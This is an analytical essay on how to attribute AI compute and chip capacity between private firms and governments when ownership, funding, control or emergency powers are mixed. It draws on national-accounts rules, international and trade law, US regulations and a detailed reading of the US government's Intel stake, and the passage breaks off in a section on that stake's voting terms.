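# How to classify mixed state and private ownership and control when comparing AI firms with governments

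## What firm-versus-state comparisons of AI count, and where mixed cases arise

Comparisons of AI companies with governments measure how much AI capability each holds, meaning the computing power, trained models, chip production and skilled staff that allow a holder to build or use advanced AI. The results matter for judging whether a government could inspect, match or take over what companies have built. These comparisons require classifying every holder as private or public, but many companies fit neither category.

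Suppose private investors own all the shares of a cloud company, but a government grant paid for a third of its newest data centre, and an emergency law lets that government take over the machines in a war. A firm or facility with both private and state ties is a hybrid case. Attribution means counting some or all of its capability as the state's. The size of any "public" total depends heavily on when a researcher thinks attribution is justified.

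States tie themselves to firms in five main ways:

- An equity stake is a holding of shares, which brings cash-flow rights (a share of profits and of the price if someone buys the firm) and usually voting rights (a share of shareholder votes, not always the same size).
- A golden share, often tiny or without economic value, carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto right, meaning the power to block listed decisions without the power to order others.
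- A state investment fund, which a government finances or runs, buys stakes in firms, sometimes through a chain of other companies.
- A contract makes the state a customer or a funder and leaves the shareholders as they were.
- Legal command needs no purchase: the law may give a government crisis command, the legal and practical ability to direct a firm's assets or output in an emergency, including by requisition, the compulsory taking or use of private property, usually with compensation.

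Control is the power to decide a firm's general policy, whether through votes, appointments, contract or law. A state can have any one of these ties to a firm without controlling it.

Commentators sometimes group different kinds of state involvement together. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* (July 2026) argues that nationalization begins with ties such as equity stakes, procurement dependence, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. Its American examples are the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and a possible 5% government stake in OpenAI, which The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described as the subject of early talks. This definition doesn't help with counting, because a firm would be "nationalized" whether the state owned 5% or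 100% of it, though it may fairly describe how governments enter an industry.

### Chips and money

Most comparisons count computing power, or "compute", because it can be estimated from chip sales, company announcements and power capacity. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes much of the open data on AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the work it does.

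The other common measure is money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares about $20.4 billion of US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone. These figures record who paid. When an agency pays a company to build a model, the money is public, but the chips, the staff and often the model itself stay with the company. Comparing spending is therefore no substitute for comparing what each side holds.

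### The sector rule and its 25% threshold

The best-known attempt to sort compute by sector comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, admitting a system if it used AI chips and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day. They then labelled each system by its owner:

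- private, if a company owns it;
- public, if a government entity or a university owns it;
- public/private, if its owners come from both sectors, or if a government supplied more than 25% of the funding of a private project.

Under this rule, the private share of total performance rose from a little under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. That leaves roughly 5% for the mixed category in 2025. These shares measure performance in 16-bit arithmetic. Using each machine's fastest number format instead raises the private share to about 85%, a difference about as large as the whole mixed category.

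The shift toward private ownership is hard to doubt, but the exact shares are less certain because the dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Pilz and colleagues warn that one added system can significantly change the distribution. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's compute, under 4% of Google's TPU chips and none of Apple's compute, whereas governments tend to announce their machines. Google alone owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the missing capacity is therefore probably private, so the 80% private share is more likely too low than too high.

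The figure is also old, since it describes March 2025 and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. In December 2026, Epoch AI's page on sector shares still gave the rise from 40% to 80%, but Epoch AI has marked the underlying dataset as deprecated and sends readers to a newer database of data centres. Estimates of who bought the chips provide a partial update. Using these, Epoch AI put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes every government-owned machine, along with those of all Chinese companies, the smaller cloud firms and xAI. The purchase data are also incomplete, especially for earlier years, but they show no sign that the public share has recovered.

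The "public" category in this scheme includes some systems that governments don't own. A cluster at a private American university is counted with El Capitan, the machine at the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The 15% is therefore an upper limit on what governments themselves owned within the dataset, excluding their part of the mixed systems.

Counting by ownership can also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out computing that governments rent. If a ministry runs its models on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, that computing is counted as private because the cloud company owns the hardware. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that public bodies may have access to private machines in this way. Davies and Vipra (2025), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, define "public compute" loosely as initiatives that use government funds to give particular groups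 access to computing, including vouchers for private cloud services. A researcher with such a voucher uses public compute by their definition but private compute by the ownership rule. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) likewise lists "Outsourced Provision", where a government partners with firms to obtain public access to AI tools, as one of four approaches to building public AI, though an ownership count would miss most of it.

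The five state ties mostly don't affect classification under the rule, which applies to machines and not to the shareholders of the company that owns them. Any cluster Intel owns would therefore count as private, despite the US government's stake in the company. Golden shares and emergency statutes don't change the classification either. A government contract matters only if it provides more than a quarter of a particular project's funding.

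Companies owned by state investment funds are hard to classify. Read literally, "the owner is a company" makes a company private even if a state fund owns all of it. Epoch AI applied the rule less literally and listed a planned cluster of Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as public/private. The same table lists a planned campus of the developer DataVolt as private, although DataVolt signed the $5 billion agreement for it with Neom, a Saudi project that belongs to the same fund. The difference may be justified, since DataVolt owns its hardware and Neom could be only a landlord, but the three-line rule doesn't settle this, so someone had to make a judgement.

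Neither Saudi project affects the 80%, because Pilz and colleagues counted only machines already in operation. The mixed category looks much more important among planned machines. It includes the one-gigawatt OpenAI project Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi and a one-gigawatt campus in France backed by French and Emirati money. Epoch AI very roughly estimated that the largest phase of the wider Abu Dhabi campus would have 20 million H100e by 2030, about as much as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Plans on this scale often shrink or are delayed, but if even a fraction goes ahead, the mixed category, which held a twentieth of the total in 2025, could determine whether firms or governments come out ahead in some regions.

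The choice of threshold could greatly change how much of the EU's AI computing capacity counts as private. The EU plans five "AI gigafactories" of at least 100,000 H100e each, and the think tank interface reports that a €20 billion fund will cover about a third of each site's capital cost. Because that share is above 25%, the sites would count as public/private even if companies owned every chip, but they would count as private if the subsidy were 24%. Together they would hold at least 500,000 H100e, ten times what Pilz and colleagues recorded for the whole EU in March 2025.

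Another option is to leave mixed cases out, as Pilz and colleagues do when they compare growth rates. They found that the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold, counting only systems that are clearly one or the other. Excluding mixed cases is sensible for measuring a trend, but it would leave their capacity out of a total.

A different classification rule would be hard to apply to this dataset. According to Epoch AI's documentation, 98% of the 482 records it describes have a sector label, but only 59% have an owner's name. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot reclassify those systems, even though China is one of the places where the question of state ties comes up most.

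### Owner, operator and user

So far "holding" compute has meant owning it, but the owner, operator and user of the same chips may be three parties, each with a claim to them. For the planned later phases of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's table lists Oracle as the owner of the cluster, with Oracle leasing it to Microsoft and Microsoft renting it to OpenAI. All three companies are private, so the choice of which one to count as the holder doesn't change the private total, though it greatly affects which company a state would need a tie with.

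Epoch AI now publishes counts of AI compute by owner and by user. Its AI Chip Owners data (2026) list rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and Epoch AI warns that the data track ownership, not usage. Its stated aim is to describe which companies control the world's compute, and it does not apply strict legal or financial criteria for ownership. It may therefore credit a technology company with chips that the company owns jointly with a property developer or outside investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) instead credits compute to the laboratory that uses it for research, training or serving its models.

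If the US government acquired 5% of OpenAI and a researcher attributed compute in proportion to shares, the government's portion would depend on whether the data count compute by owner or by user. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, so data on owners would give the government almost nothing. Data on users put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is about 87,000 H100e.

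The user of chips can also change much faster than their owner. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic, as Epoch AI reported in May. xAI kept ownership of the chips, but a count by user would move all of them to Anthropic. Adding the two kinds of count together would be worse than choosing either, since it would count the same chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by listing chips under their owner or operator and not again under tenants.

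Comparisons also need a rule for who counts as the user of compute. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines and sell access to them, and the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns this compute based on who pays for it and who books the revenue. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so it counts as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for it and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue, so it does not count as OpenAI's. The choice of whether to count this compute may shift a developer's estimate by 10–25%. A government that buys access to a model through a cloud has even less control, because it gets answers from the machines but has no say over what else they do.

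Whether compute is classified by owner or by operator affects the totals only when the two come from different sectors. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists an Abu Dhabi government department as the owner of the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud and the American company Oracle as its operator. The cloud's more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips therefore count as state compute if classified by owner, but as private, foreign compute if classified by operator.

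### What "China" and "sovereign AI" cover

Two sources use "China" as a label for something other than the Chinese state. In the AI Chip Owners data, it covers chips that Epoch AI infers went to companies based in mainland China, and Epoch AI says explicitly that it does not mean the Chinese government. The data list smuggled chips separately and omit capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The whole category should not be classified as either state or private, because being based in China does not make a company part of the government, and the category does not separate state-owned telecoms operators from platforms with private founders. Pilz and colleagues' finding that China had about 15% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 refers to machines located in China, whoever owns them.

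"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing investments that governments outside the United States support or facilitate to further their national interests. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI judges that companies, not states, own most of them. Counting that 15% as government purchases would therefore overstate what governments own, perhaps by a lot. CNAS tracks 185 projects under a narrower definition, which requires both material public investment and an explicit link to national strategic interests. More than three-fifths of them have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

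One South Korean entry in the index shows how much a project's label can differ from its ownership. The government helped to fund A.X K1, a large language model, under a national programme for sovereign models. SK Telecom, which led the work, bought the 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips used during training, then released the model for anyone to download and modify. The project is private if classified by who owns the chips, but mixed if classified by who paid for the model. No single holder could claim the model once its weights were public.

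## Choosing a criterion: tests from statistics, trade law and international law

The right way to count a hybrid case depends on what the comparison is for. Suppose a firm owns 100,000 H100e of computing power. The state holds 10% of its shares and votes, and buys 60% of what it sells, but has no board seat. A reader asking who profits from the firm would count 10,000 H100e as the state's. One asking whose money keeps the firm running might count 60,000. Someone asking who runs it would count none, and a war planner asking what the state could command might count all 100,000.

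All these totals are defensible, so an author who leaves the question unstated could justify almost any figure. Each question has a criterion that fits it:

| Question | Criterion | Ground for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Who profits? | Ownership | Cash-flow rights |
| Who paid? | Funding | Grants, loans and purchases |
| Who decides in ordinary times? | Control | Power over the firm's general policy |
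| Who could direct the asset in a crisis? | Crisis command | Legal and practical ability to give orders in an emergency |

### The case for and against each criterion

Ownership is the easiest criterion to apply. Listed companies disclose their large shareholders, and because shares add up to 100%, an analyst who divides a firm's chips among its shareholders in proportion to their stakes never counts a chip twice. Ownership is also the right criterion for questions about wealth, such as how much a treasury would gain if AI companies became enormously profitable.

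An ownership count fails when a government's share of a firm's profits differs from its power over the firm. A government with 10% of a cloud company can collect dividends or sell its shares, but it can't take a tenth of the chips and train a model on them. Governments can also keep power over a firm after selling most of it. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found that governments still controlled 62.4% of privatized firms at the end of 2000, after the largest wave of privatization in history. In civil-law countries they tended to keep large stakes. In common-law countries they typically used golden shares, which an ownership count would record as a stake at or near zero. Some of those golden shares may have carried only narrow vetoes, which give a government influence but don't let it decide general policy, so 62.4% is probably too high for control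 in that stricter sense.

Funding shows who made a capability possible. A grant gives the government no shares, so counting ownership misses public money even where a data centre wouldn't exist without it. This makes funding the natural criterion for an audit of what taxpayers paid for, and helps explain why Pilz and colleagues have a 25% funding rule.

However, past funding gives a government little control over what a company does later. If a government pays half the cost of a cluster through a grant with no conditions, it can't stop the company from using every chip for advertising the following year. Buying 60% of the invented firm's output also doesn't give the state 60% of the firm's computing power.

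Control is the criterion closest to the everyday meaning of holding something. Whoever sets a company's general policy decides which models it trains, whom it serves and whether it builds another data centre, no matter who receives the dividends. A company normally has one general policy, so this criterion usually puts each firm in a single category. That is a weakness near the boundary between categories, where a small change in voting rights can move 100,000 H100e from one to the other.

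Control fails as a criterion in an emergency. A company with no state shareholder, no state customer and no official on its board may still have to hand over its machines when a government invokes a wartime statute. A count based on control the day before would be accurate for ordinary conditions but would not show that the government could take the machines.

Crisis command is the right criterion for judging whether a government could take over what companies have built. But a government with a broad emergency law can command nearly any firm on its territory, so nearly all of the country's AI would count as public. The total would be the same whether the government owned every chip or none. Legal power may also exceed practical ability, since a government that seizes a data centre still needs people who can run it.

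Control is the best of the four criteria for a single headline figure, because AI capability matters mainly for what its holder can do with it. An author can report ownership, funding and crisis command alongside it. But control is the hardest of the four to observe, so anyone who uses it needs a test for it. Statisticians, judges and trade officials have all devised such tests.

### National accounts: who sets general policy

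The closest existing model for a firm-versus-state count is the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for compiling gross domestic product and other economic statistics. Statisticians who use it must assign each firm as a whole to exactly one sector. The United Nations' *Update of the 2008 SNA* states that the standard has no legal force and exists to make countries' figures comparable.

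The SNA distinguishes ownership from control. In its 2024 draft of the revised chapter on sectors, the United Nations defines control as the ability to determine a corporation's general policy, meaning the key financial and operating policies that bear on its strategic aims. The controller need not manage the firm day to day or make its technical judgements. For example, a government could set a company's criteria for certifying aircraft as airworthy and leave each approval to the company's experts. By the same reasoning, a state could control an AI laboratory without choosing how it trains its models.

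The draft gives eight indicators of government control:

- **Votes.** A majority of the votes normally amounts to control. Statisticians add together the holdings of all public bodies.
- **The board.** The power to appoint or remove most directors will probably amount to control. A veto over candidates can count too, if it influences the choice.
- **Key staff.** If the government's hold on the board is weak, the power to appoint the chief executive, chair or finance director may be decisive.
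- **Key committees.** A public-sector majority on the committees that set financial and operating policy could amount to control.
- **Golden shares and options.** A golden share is not control in itself. It counts if it lets the government determine general policy in particular circumstances, and then only from the date when those circumstances exist. Statisticians treat an option to buy shares in a similar way.
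- **Regulation.** A government can regulate even a firm's prices without controlling its general policy. Regulation so tight that it dictates how the firm does business could be control.
- **A dominant customer.** If all of a firm's sales go to the public sector, there is clear scope for dominant influence. Even a minority of private customers usually implies that the firm makes its own decisions.
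- **Government lending.** Control is possible if the government attaches stricter conditions than a bank would set for a healthy private firm, or if nobody else would lend.

One indicator can be enough to establish government control, and several weaker ones can be enough together. The test has no formula for combining them, so the decision is a matter of judgement, but similar cases require similar judgements. This consistency is useful when comparing AI in rival countries. If a small stake with certain rights counts as control when the Chinese government holds it, the same stake and rights must also count when the US government holds them.

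Two exclusions keep most of the economy from being classified as public. Laws that apply to all firms, or to a whole industry, don't count as control of any one firm. And a firm's status should generally depend on what the government can do under normal conditions, not in wars, civil disorders or natural disasters. An analyst who follows the SNA therefore can't classify a firm as public because the government could command it in a crisis. This second exclusion makes sense for statistics that track how an economy works from year to year, but it doesn't show that emergency powers are unimportant.

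The 2025 revision left most of this unchanged. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the theoretical framework of the 2008 edition, and the 2024 draft keeps the eight indicators and the exclusion of wars. The draft rewords the test for golden shares but still doesn't treat them as control. It also says that products such as cloud computing don't affect how statisticians sort firms into sectors, so AI companies get no special treatment.

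The more consequential change is the draft's new practical rule that a private investor has control only with more than 50% of the votes, even though the 2008 and 2025 texts both recognise that a shareholder with well under half can control a company if the other shareholders are scattered or passive. For governments, statisticians may need to consider the broader indicators. Suppose that a state and a founder each hold 45% of a chipmaker. The founder's stake can't establish control under the 50% rule, but the state's could if combined with a loan condition or a veto over directors. In a comparison of firms with states, this difference can only make doubtful cases more likely to be classified as public.

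The SNA also separates governments from the businesses they control. The United Nations' draft chapter *General government and the public sector* puts both in the public sector, but calls a controlled unit a "public corporation" if it sells most of its output at prices that affect how much people supply and buy. As a rough guide, its sales should cover at least half of its production costs over several years. Other controlled units belong to general government. A weapons laboratory's supercomputer would normally fall under general government, while a state-controlled telecoms company that rents out chips at market prices would be a public corporation.

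Comparisons of AI holders would benefit from the same division. A ministry can simply use its own machines, while a government that wants to use a public corporation's machines may have to break the corporation's contracts with paying customers. Both belong in the public total, but they should be listed on separate lines.

### State responsibility: whose act was it?

International lawyers need a test of attribution for a different reason, which is to decide when a state must answer for something that someone else did. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Private conduct is generally not attributable to a state. Three of the articles cover the situations that matter most for firms:

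- Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs, such as ministries, courts and local governments. A state can't escape responsibility by denying in its own law that a body is one of its organs.
- Article 5 attributes the conduct of other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, its policing is an act of the state and its ticket sales are not.
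- Article 8 attributes the conduct of anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these links is enough, but it must relate to the particular act.

State ownership is not enough by itself under these articles. The bodies that Article 5 covers have governmental authority in common, which a private prison company can have and a state-owned manufacturer can lack. The Commission's commentary on Article 5 therefore lists a state's share of a company's capital among the criteria that are "not decisive".

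The commentary on Article 8 adds that international law generally respects the separation between a company and its owner, except where the company is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion. A state-owned company's acts are therefore presumed not to be attributable to the state. The Commission cites a dispute before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in which a state-owned oil company had seized property. The claimant had not proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure, so the tribunal did not attribute it to the state. The tribunal did attribute companies' acts to the state in other cases, where the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

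Courts have set different standards for how much control is enough. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, a rebel force it supported. The Court found that the contras received heavy US subsidies and were highly dependent on the United States. But it held that the United States would be responsible for the abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

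In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disapproved of this approach and applied a lower standard, "overall control", to armed forces that the Yugoslav authorities supported. Under this standard, a state had to help plan and supervise military operations, not just supply money and equipment, but it didn't have to order each operation. The Commission plays down the conflict between the judgments. It notes that the tribunal dealt with individuals' criminal responsibility, and that the issue in *Tadić* was which rules of humanitarian law applied, not whether a state was responsible.

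Neither court accepted financing as enough to attribute a group's acts to a state, and this agreement is more useful for classifying AI firms than the courts' dispute. If a rebel force can depend heavily on a government and still commit acts that aren't the government's, then a laboratory's dependence on public grants can't by itself show that it acts for the state.

The Articles can't be used to calculate a total, however, because they attribute acts to states, not possessions. If a government instructed a private laboratory to carry out a cyberattack, the attack would be an act of the state, but the laboratory's 100,000 chips would still belong to the laboratory. The high standard of proof also suits cases where attribution can make a state liable for a serious wrong. Misclassifying a data centre does much less harm, so an analyst can reasonably accept weaker evidence.

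### Trade law: what makes a firm a "public body"

World Trade Organization (WTO) law suits a count better because it classifies the firm as well as the act. The WTO's subsidy agreement covers financial contributions by a government or "any public body". A public body's contributions are attributed directly to the state, while a private firm's are attributed to the state only on proof that the government or a public body entrusted or directed the firm to make them.

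The leading ruling, DS379, concerned duties that the United States had imposed on Chinese steel pipe, woven sacks and tyres to offset subsidies. The United States argued that any entity a government controls is a public body, and a WTO panel agreed. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reversed that interpretation. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. It reasoned that a majority shareholding doesn't show that a government meaningfully controls a firm, much less that it has given the firm governmental authority.

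Ownership and control still matter as evidence under the ruling. If a government has many formal means of control over a firm and has used them meaningfully, an investigator may infer that the firm exercises governmental authority, even if no law expressly grants it. The Appellate Body also told investigators to consider all of a firm's relevant characteristics and not to focus unduly on one.

According to Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Issues Ruling on US Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties*, the Appellate Body found too little evidence of governmental authority in the state-owned enterprises it examined, but enough evidence that state-owned commercial banks exercised governmental functions on behalf of the Chinese government. All of these firms were state-owned, so ownership alone did not decide the findings, which depended on evidence of what the firms did for the state.

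The test has drawn serious objections. The panel had worried that governments could hide behind nominally private firms that they ran. The US government argued, in a statement published by WITA, that the treaty does not require governmental authority and that the narrow reading favours non-market economies that operate through state-owned firms. In a 2019 WTO ruling, a dissenting member of the Appellate Body wrote that the criteria needed clarification. According to Third World Network, the majority did ease one burden on investigators. Once they have established that a body is public, they need not connect each of its acts to a specific government function.

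The American objection is persuasive when the question is who holds AI capability. A majority state-owned chipmaker that only makes and sells chips exercises no obvious governmental authority, so it might well not be a public body under the WTO test. Yet its government can choose the directors and through them decide which customers to supply, so counting its production capacity as private would be misleading. The WTO test is too narrow for this purpose, although its requirement for evidence beyond shareholdings is worth keeping.

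### American rules: lists, thresholds and unused power

Some US rules replace most of this judgement with a list. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Defense Department to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company can qualify because the Chinese military owns or controls it, or because it contributes to China's defence industry under "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. A company with only private shareholders can therefore appear on the list. For a count of AI capability, a listing is evidence of a military link worth investigating, but it doesn't establish that the state owns or controls the company. Absence from the list proves little, because the department may not have examined the company.

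The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports to foreign companies and other parties on its lists. Its affiliates rule, published on September 30, 2025, extends those restrictions to companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. A state's shareholding counts toward that threshold only if the state body that holds it is listed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the US and China, so the suspension is weak evidence about whether 50% is a good threshold.

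A fixed percentage works well for export control because an exporter can check a shareholding without learning how a foreign board makes decisions, and two exporters with the same information should reach the same answer. But an owner can sell down to 49% and keep most of its influence. The same risk applies to comparisons of AI capability if a widely used threshold gives firms or governments a reason to arrange their shareholdings around it.

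US rules for screening foreign investment take nearly the opposite approach. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". An investor can have that power through a majority or a dominant minority of votes, seats on the board, a special share, a contract, or an informal arrangement to act with others.

This is much broader than the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's approach, which looked for proof that the state had used its ownership to bring about a particular result. The approaches differ because judges decide who was responsible for a past act, while officials who screen an investment have to consider what the investor could do later. AI capability is also about what a holder could do, so unused power should count in a comparison. The analyst still has to show that the power extends to the firm's general policy, because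 a right to decide one important matter may be only a veto.

### The invented firm under each test

Under most of these tests, the invented firm, with its 10% state shareholding and 60% of sales to the state, is either classified as private or not attributed to the state. This assumes that many private investors hold the other 90% of the shares, and that the state has no special rights over the firm and has not lent it money.

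| Test | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Private corporation | The state prevents it from serving private customers |
| State responsibility | Its acts are not the state's | The state instructs it to carry out a particular act |
| WTO subsidy law | Private body | It exercises governmental authority |
| Affiliates rule, if in force | Not covered | Listed parties own at least 50% |
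| Section 1260H | Possible listing, if Chinese | The Defense Department finds no qualifying military link |
| US investment screening, if the state is foreign | Probably no control | A contract lets the state decide important matters |

The national-accounts result depends mostly on the 40% of sales that go to private customers. Because of those sales, a statistician would usually infer that the firm makes its own decisions, even though the state is by far its largest buyer. The inference would be weaker if the state could veto the private customers or if they bought only what the state didn't want. The 10% shareholding makes little difference. If a state-owned company held those shares, the firm would be at the very bottom of the 10–50% range in which the SNA recognises some influence but not control.

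Section 1260H could lead to a different classification, because a company's work for the military can matter as much as its ownership. If the firm were Chinese and the army were its main customer, the Defense Department might list it as a military company while a statistician correctly recorded it as private. The 25% funding rule is harder to apply, because someone would have to decide whether the state's purchases of finished services count as funding.

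The tests disagree more if the state's stake rises from 10% to 51% of the shares and votes. A statistician would normally classify the whole firm as a public corporation and count all 100,000 H100e as public, while an analyst who divided the chips by ownership would count 51,000. The WTO's Appellate Body would still require evidence of governmental authority, and an international court would still ask whether the state had directed the specific act in dispute. The affiliates rule would apply only if the state's holding company were on a US list.

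An analyst therefore can't cite DS379 to show that a majority state-owned chipmaker is private, or a Section 1260H listing to show that a Chinese platform belongs to the state. The ruling concerns who is giving a subsidy, and the listing concerns links to the military. The SNA's indicators are the best starting point for deciding who holds the chips, but they deliberately leave out what a government could do in a war.

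## Reading a government equity stake

A government's shareholding is easy to misread. The percentage in a press release may include shares that the government doesn't have yet, and the total behind it may leave out shares that the company has since sold to others. An analyst can get a more useful figure by asking six questions in order:

1. How many shares has the government received?
2. How many shares exist in total on the same date?
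3. What share of profits and of votes do they carry?
4. Has the government promised to vote in a particular way?
5. Does it have board seats or rights to information?
6. What could warrants or other conditions change?

The US government's stake in Intel is a good worked example because Intel has published the full agreement. The relevant capability is chip production, not computing power, so the figures below are not in H100e.

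### The shares delivered

In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the US Commerce Department for $8.87 billion. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reported that the money came from awards the government had already made but not yet paid. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, a notice that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after major events, attributes about $5.7 billion to the unpaid remainder of a grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The other $3.2 billion would come through Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence, as Intel did the work.

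The deal closed five days later. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, the company received the $5.7 billion that day and issued 274.6 million shares to the department. It put the other 158.7 million in escrow and releases one to the department for every $20 of defence money it receives under Secure Enclave.

These releases have been slow. Intel released 3 million shares in 2025, according to *Earnings (Loss) Per Share and Stockholders' Equity*, a note to its accounts for that year. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter reports another 13 million released in the first half of 2026 and 143 million still in escrow. By June 27, 2026, the department had received about 290 million shares, two-thirds of the number in the announcement.

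The department is guaranteed about half of the remaining shares. When the period for Secure Enclave payments ends, it gets half of any shares still in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the rest. If the department sells none of its shares, it will end up with between 362 million and 433 million.

Until then, nobody votes the escrowed shares. Under Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025), they stay in Intel's name, and the department has no ownership, voting or economic rights in them before release. Delaware law, which governs Intel, generally bars a company from voting its own stock. Intel's share counts fit this reading. Intel (2026) reported 5,021 million shares outstanding on March 16, the date that determined who could vote at its 2026 annual meeting. Its balance sheet listed 5,023 million on March 28, a figure that includes escrowed shares only after their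 release. If the roughly 150 million shares then in escrow had carried votes, the March 16 count would have been close to 5,170 million.

### The denominator behind 9.9%

The announced 9.9% stake in Intel appears to be calculated from the number of shares outstanding before the government's shares were issued. Intel had 4,377 million shares outstanding on June 28, 2025, and the government's 433.3 million new shares are 9.9% of that. Bloomberg described the stake as a share of Intel's "fully diluted" common stock, a count that normally adds shares a company may have to issue later, such as employees' stock awards. The 4,377 million includes neither those awards nor the new shares. Adding only the new shares lowers the stake to 9.0%.

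| What the count includes | Government's shares (millions) | All shares (millions) | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All promised shares, over the shares that existed before the deal | 433.3 | 4,377 | 9.9% |
| All promised shares, over old and new shares together | 433.3 | 4,810 | 9.0% |
| Shares delivered at closing, August 2025 | 274.6 | 4,652 | 5.9% |
| After the sale to SoftBank, September 2025 | 274.6 | 4,739 | 5.8% |
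| After the sale to Nvidia, end of 2025 | 278 | 4,994 | 5.6% |
| End of June 2026 | 290 | 5,043 | 5.8% |
| After the public share sale, August 2026 | 290 | 5,286 | 5.5% |

Most of the fall comes from excluding the escrowed shares, which lowers the stake from 9.0% to 5.9%. Intel's later share sales had a smaller effect. It sold 87 million shares to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and 215 million to Nvidia. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports an offering of 210.5 million shares at $95 each, and the banks that handled the offering exercised an option to buy another 31.6 million. The three sales added 544 million shares, but the government's stake fell by less than half a percentage point after closing, partly because escrow releases added to its holding.

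The 5.5% in the last row is an estimate that adds the August sale to the 5,044 million shares outstanding on July 17, and assumes that Intel released no more escrowed shares and that the department sold none. The department has been free to sell since August 27, 2026, but only through broadly marketed offerings or government auctions, so a large sale would be easy to notice.

On the same share count, the stake would rise to 8.0% if Intel received all the defence money, and to 6.8% if it received no more of it. The stake could reach the 9.9% reported in headlines only if Intel bought back a large number of its own shares or the government exercised its warrants.

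Analysts should also avoid taking the denominator from a company's earnings per share. Intel's calculation for the second quarter of 2026 used an average of 5,104 million shares, more than the 5,043 million outstanding at the end of the quarter, mainly because accountants include the 71 million escrowed shares that the department will get in any case. Including them makes sense when dividing up a profit or loss, but they can't be voted.

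### Profits and votes

The department holds common stock, so its 5.5% stake entitles it to 5.5% of any dividends and, nominally, 5.5% of the votes. Its 290 million shares were worth about $27.6 billion at the August offering price. It had paid about $6.0 billion for them, not counting $2.3 billion in earlier grants.

The government's share of an Intel factory can be smaller than its share of Intel, however, because Intel owns some factories jointly with other investors. Brookfield, an investment company, owns 49% of the company that is building two new chip factories in Arizona, so the government's indirect financial stake in them is 5.5% of Intel's 51%, or about 2.8%. Intel still directs how the factories operate and has the right to buy all the wafers they make. If the two factories could make 100,000 wafers a month, counting by ownership would assign 2,800 to the government and 49,000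 to Brookfield, while counting by control would assign all 100,000 to Intel.

A stake can also carry more voting power than its size suggests, because many shareholders don't vote. Holders of 79% of Intel's shares took part in the May 2026 meeting, in person or by proxy. The department had about 280 million votes on the record date, which was 5.6% of all shares but 7% of the shares represented at the meeting.

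### The promise to vote with the board

The department must cast those votes for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends and against any that the board doesn't. It must also attend shareholder meetings so that its shares count toward the minimum needed for a valid meeting.

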